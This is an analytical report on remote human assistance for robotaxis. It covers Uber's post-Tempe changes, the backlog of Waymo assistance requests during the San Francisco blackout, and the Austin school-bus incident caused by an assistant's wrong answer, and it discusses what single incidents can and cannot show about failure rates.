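Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car. When the operator in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer suppresses braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of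 impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this doesn't show whether they would increase at the speed of the Tempe crash.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis carry no operator. When a car needs help, it can contact a remote human assistant for information or advice, but the car still does the driving. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report carried by *Cyprus Mail*, explains that Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions the cars send them.

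Remote assistants can also help after a crash. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. The assistant had no part in the decision to brake.

In this arrangement, the car sends a specific question to an assistant, so a bored operator does not have to notice a hazard unaided. The arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help, an assistant being free, and the assistant answering correctly.

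### San Francisco: many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request for confirmation before crossing. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers.

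The city's emergency records show what happened on the streets. The timeline combines the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, with text messages reported in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | The fire department sends crews to the substation. A Waymo car is blocking traffic there, and firefighters have to move it. |
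| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the *San Francisco Chronicle* that its cars are still serving the city. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first arrives within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocks another. |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine. |
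| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who called Waymo about the same car is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems with automated cars than at any other time that day. |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear, and says that they were clear before 7 p.m. |

Waymo told the regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the remaining 4%. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused the number of stoppages with the number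 of cars.

Each stoppage lasted more than two minutes, so together they total at least 53 hours. This total doesn't measure how long assistants took to answer, because some cars may have stopped for traffic jams. Some may also have stopped several times at one junction. Even if every stoppage had been a wait for confirmation at a different dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved such a wait.

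The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars, hundreds of which had needed help, had also slowed the hotline.

The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff put their emergency duties ahead of reporting. But it acknowledges that the disruption caused by Waymo's stranded cars is hard to separate from the effects of the blackout.

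### One instruction for the whole fleet

The San Francisco backlog is a real example of the simultaneous requests in the queueing calculations. The cars sent requests about different junctions, but largely for the same reason. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it began operating, and that they worked during smaller outages. With a larger fleet, the checks became a cause of delay.

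During the blackout, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in stages. It then announced fleet-wide updates that give the cars information about regional outages and let them cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The updates let Waymo handle a shared problem centrally instead of answering the same kind of request hundreds of times, but an error in the shared information would also reach every car. Waymo has not published a test of how many requests the updates prevent.

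At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It described adjustments to its driving system, more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems. SFCTA notes that the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate whether Waymo could handle another surge.

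Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would shorten a queue like the one in San Francisco but would not prevent it.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during emergencies and major events. Holiday traffic can stop cars for many reasons, so this second episode doesn't show that the changes made after the blackout failed.

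### Austin: the assistant answers "No"

In San Francisco the answers came late, but in Austin the answer was wrong. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions on such a road to stop and remain stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this sequence:

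1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

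Nobody was hurt. The car was right to stop and would have obeyed the law if it had waited, but its request for help led to a violation. The experiments on combined decisions also pointed to the danger that asking for help can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the scene or misunderstood the question. The wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made the answer clearer, and a "can't tell" option would have let an unsure assistant keep the car waiting.

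The system could also have checked the answer. If its cameras still detected a stop arm, it could have treated the "No" as a conflict and asked someone else before moving. This would be worthwhile because a needless wait behind a bus takes about a minute, while wrongly driving on could kill a child. The check would work only if the car could recognise the signals reliably, and it may have been unsure of them, since it asked.

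### A recall and a second inquiry

Waymo already knew about problems with school buses and had filed a recall in December 2025 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off before its signals ended. Waymo had finished updating the software by mid-November, about two months before the car in Austin passed the bus.

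That doesn't prove the update failed in this case, because the assistant's answer could have released even a car with perfect software. But repairing the software may not be enough if a person can still give the wrong instruction. In both the recall and the Austin case, cars stopped correctly and then set off too soon, but the causes may differ.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that he also said none of the events under investigation involved a collision and that Waymo performs better around school buses than human drivers do. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were running, and a district spokesperson said the company refused.

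In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause for the Austin incident. CBS News reported that the NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

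### What triggered each request

| Event | What is public about the trigger | When the system alerted a person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The system predicted a collision that it could not avoid within its braking limits | 0.2 seconds before impact, after a one-second delay | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact |
| San Francisco | Cars sometimes asked for confirmation at dark signals, but Waymo's account gives no criteria | While cars waited at junctions | Answered, in some cases late |
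| Austin | The wording of the question, but not the reason for asking it | After the car had stopped for the bus | Gave a wrong answer, and the car drove on |

Only the Tempe trigger has been publicly described in any detail, and it was a rule about braking limits. In San Francisco and Austin, several designs could have produced the same behaviour. The cars might have requested human input whenever their confidence was low, or followed a fixed instruction to request it for every school bus or for some dark traffic signals. Or they might have detected a conflict, for example between a camera image that seemed to show a stop arm and a map or traffic pattern that suggested an open road.

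If the Austin car asked because of a conflict, the detector worked and the assistant failed. If the car asks about every stopped bus, the request doesn't show whether it can detect errors. Waymo could settle which is true by publishing the conditions that trigger each type of question.

### What single incidents can't show about rates

Investigators open inquiries when something goes wrong, so they do not examine cases where an assistant correctly answers "Yes" and the car stays stopped behind a school bus. The Austin case therefore shows that an assistant can wrongly release a car, but not how often this happens. The frequency matters because one wrong answer in 50 would be alarming, while one in 50,000 might be better than the car could achieve alone.

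Even when the number of trips is known, a single crash gives only an imprecise estimate of the crash rate. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. That count isn't a fair sample, because it stops at the crash that prompted the investigation. Even if it were, one fatal crash would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 trips and one in 2 million.

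Uber's records of distracted operators have a similar weakness, in that they can't show what share of operators used their phones. The company found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but it usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible infraction. The operator in Tempe had no disciplinary record.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each group met a stopped school bus, as well as how many violations each committed. Waymo points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers around Austin's school buses, while its own cars had at least two dozen by January 2026. Human drivers also make up nearly all the traffic. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human compliance there was poor, but one bus stop is weak evidence about a whole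 city.

The NHTSA finding about the update has the same limitation. If, to use invented numbers, Waymo's cars had illegally passed ten buses in the three school months before the update and 15 in the nine school months after it, most of the incidents would have followed the update even though the monthly rate had halved. A growing fleet would make the comparison harder still. NHTSA noted in an October 2025 filing that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so even a rare fault would recur. The finding does show that the update had not eliminated the problem.

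The companies' logs contain at least some of the missing numbers. For each type of question, a company could report how many its cars sent, how long the answers took, and how many answers were wrong in a random sample reviewed by a second person. It could also report what the car would have done without an answer. Hospitals already record comparable details for their sepsis alerts.
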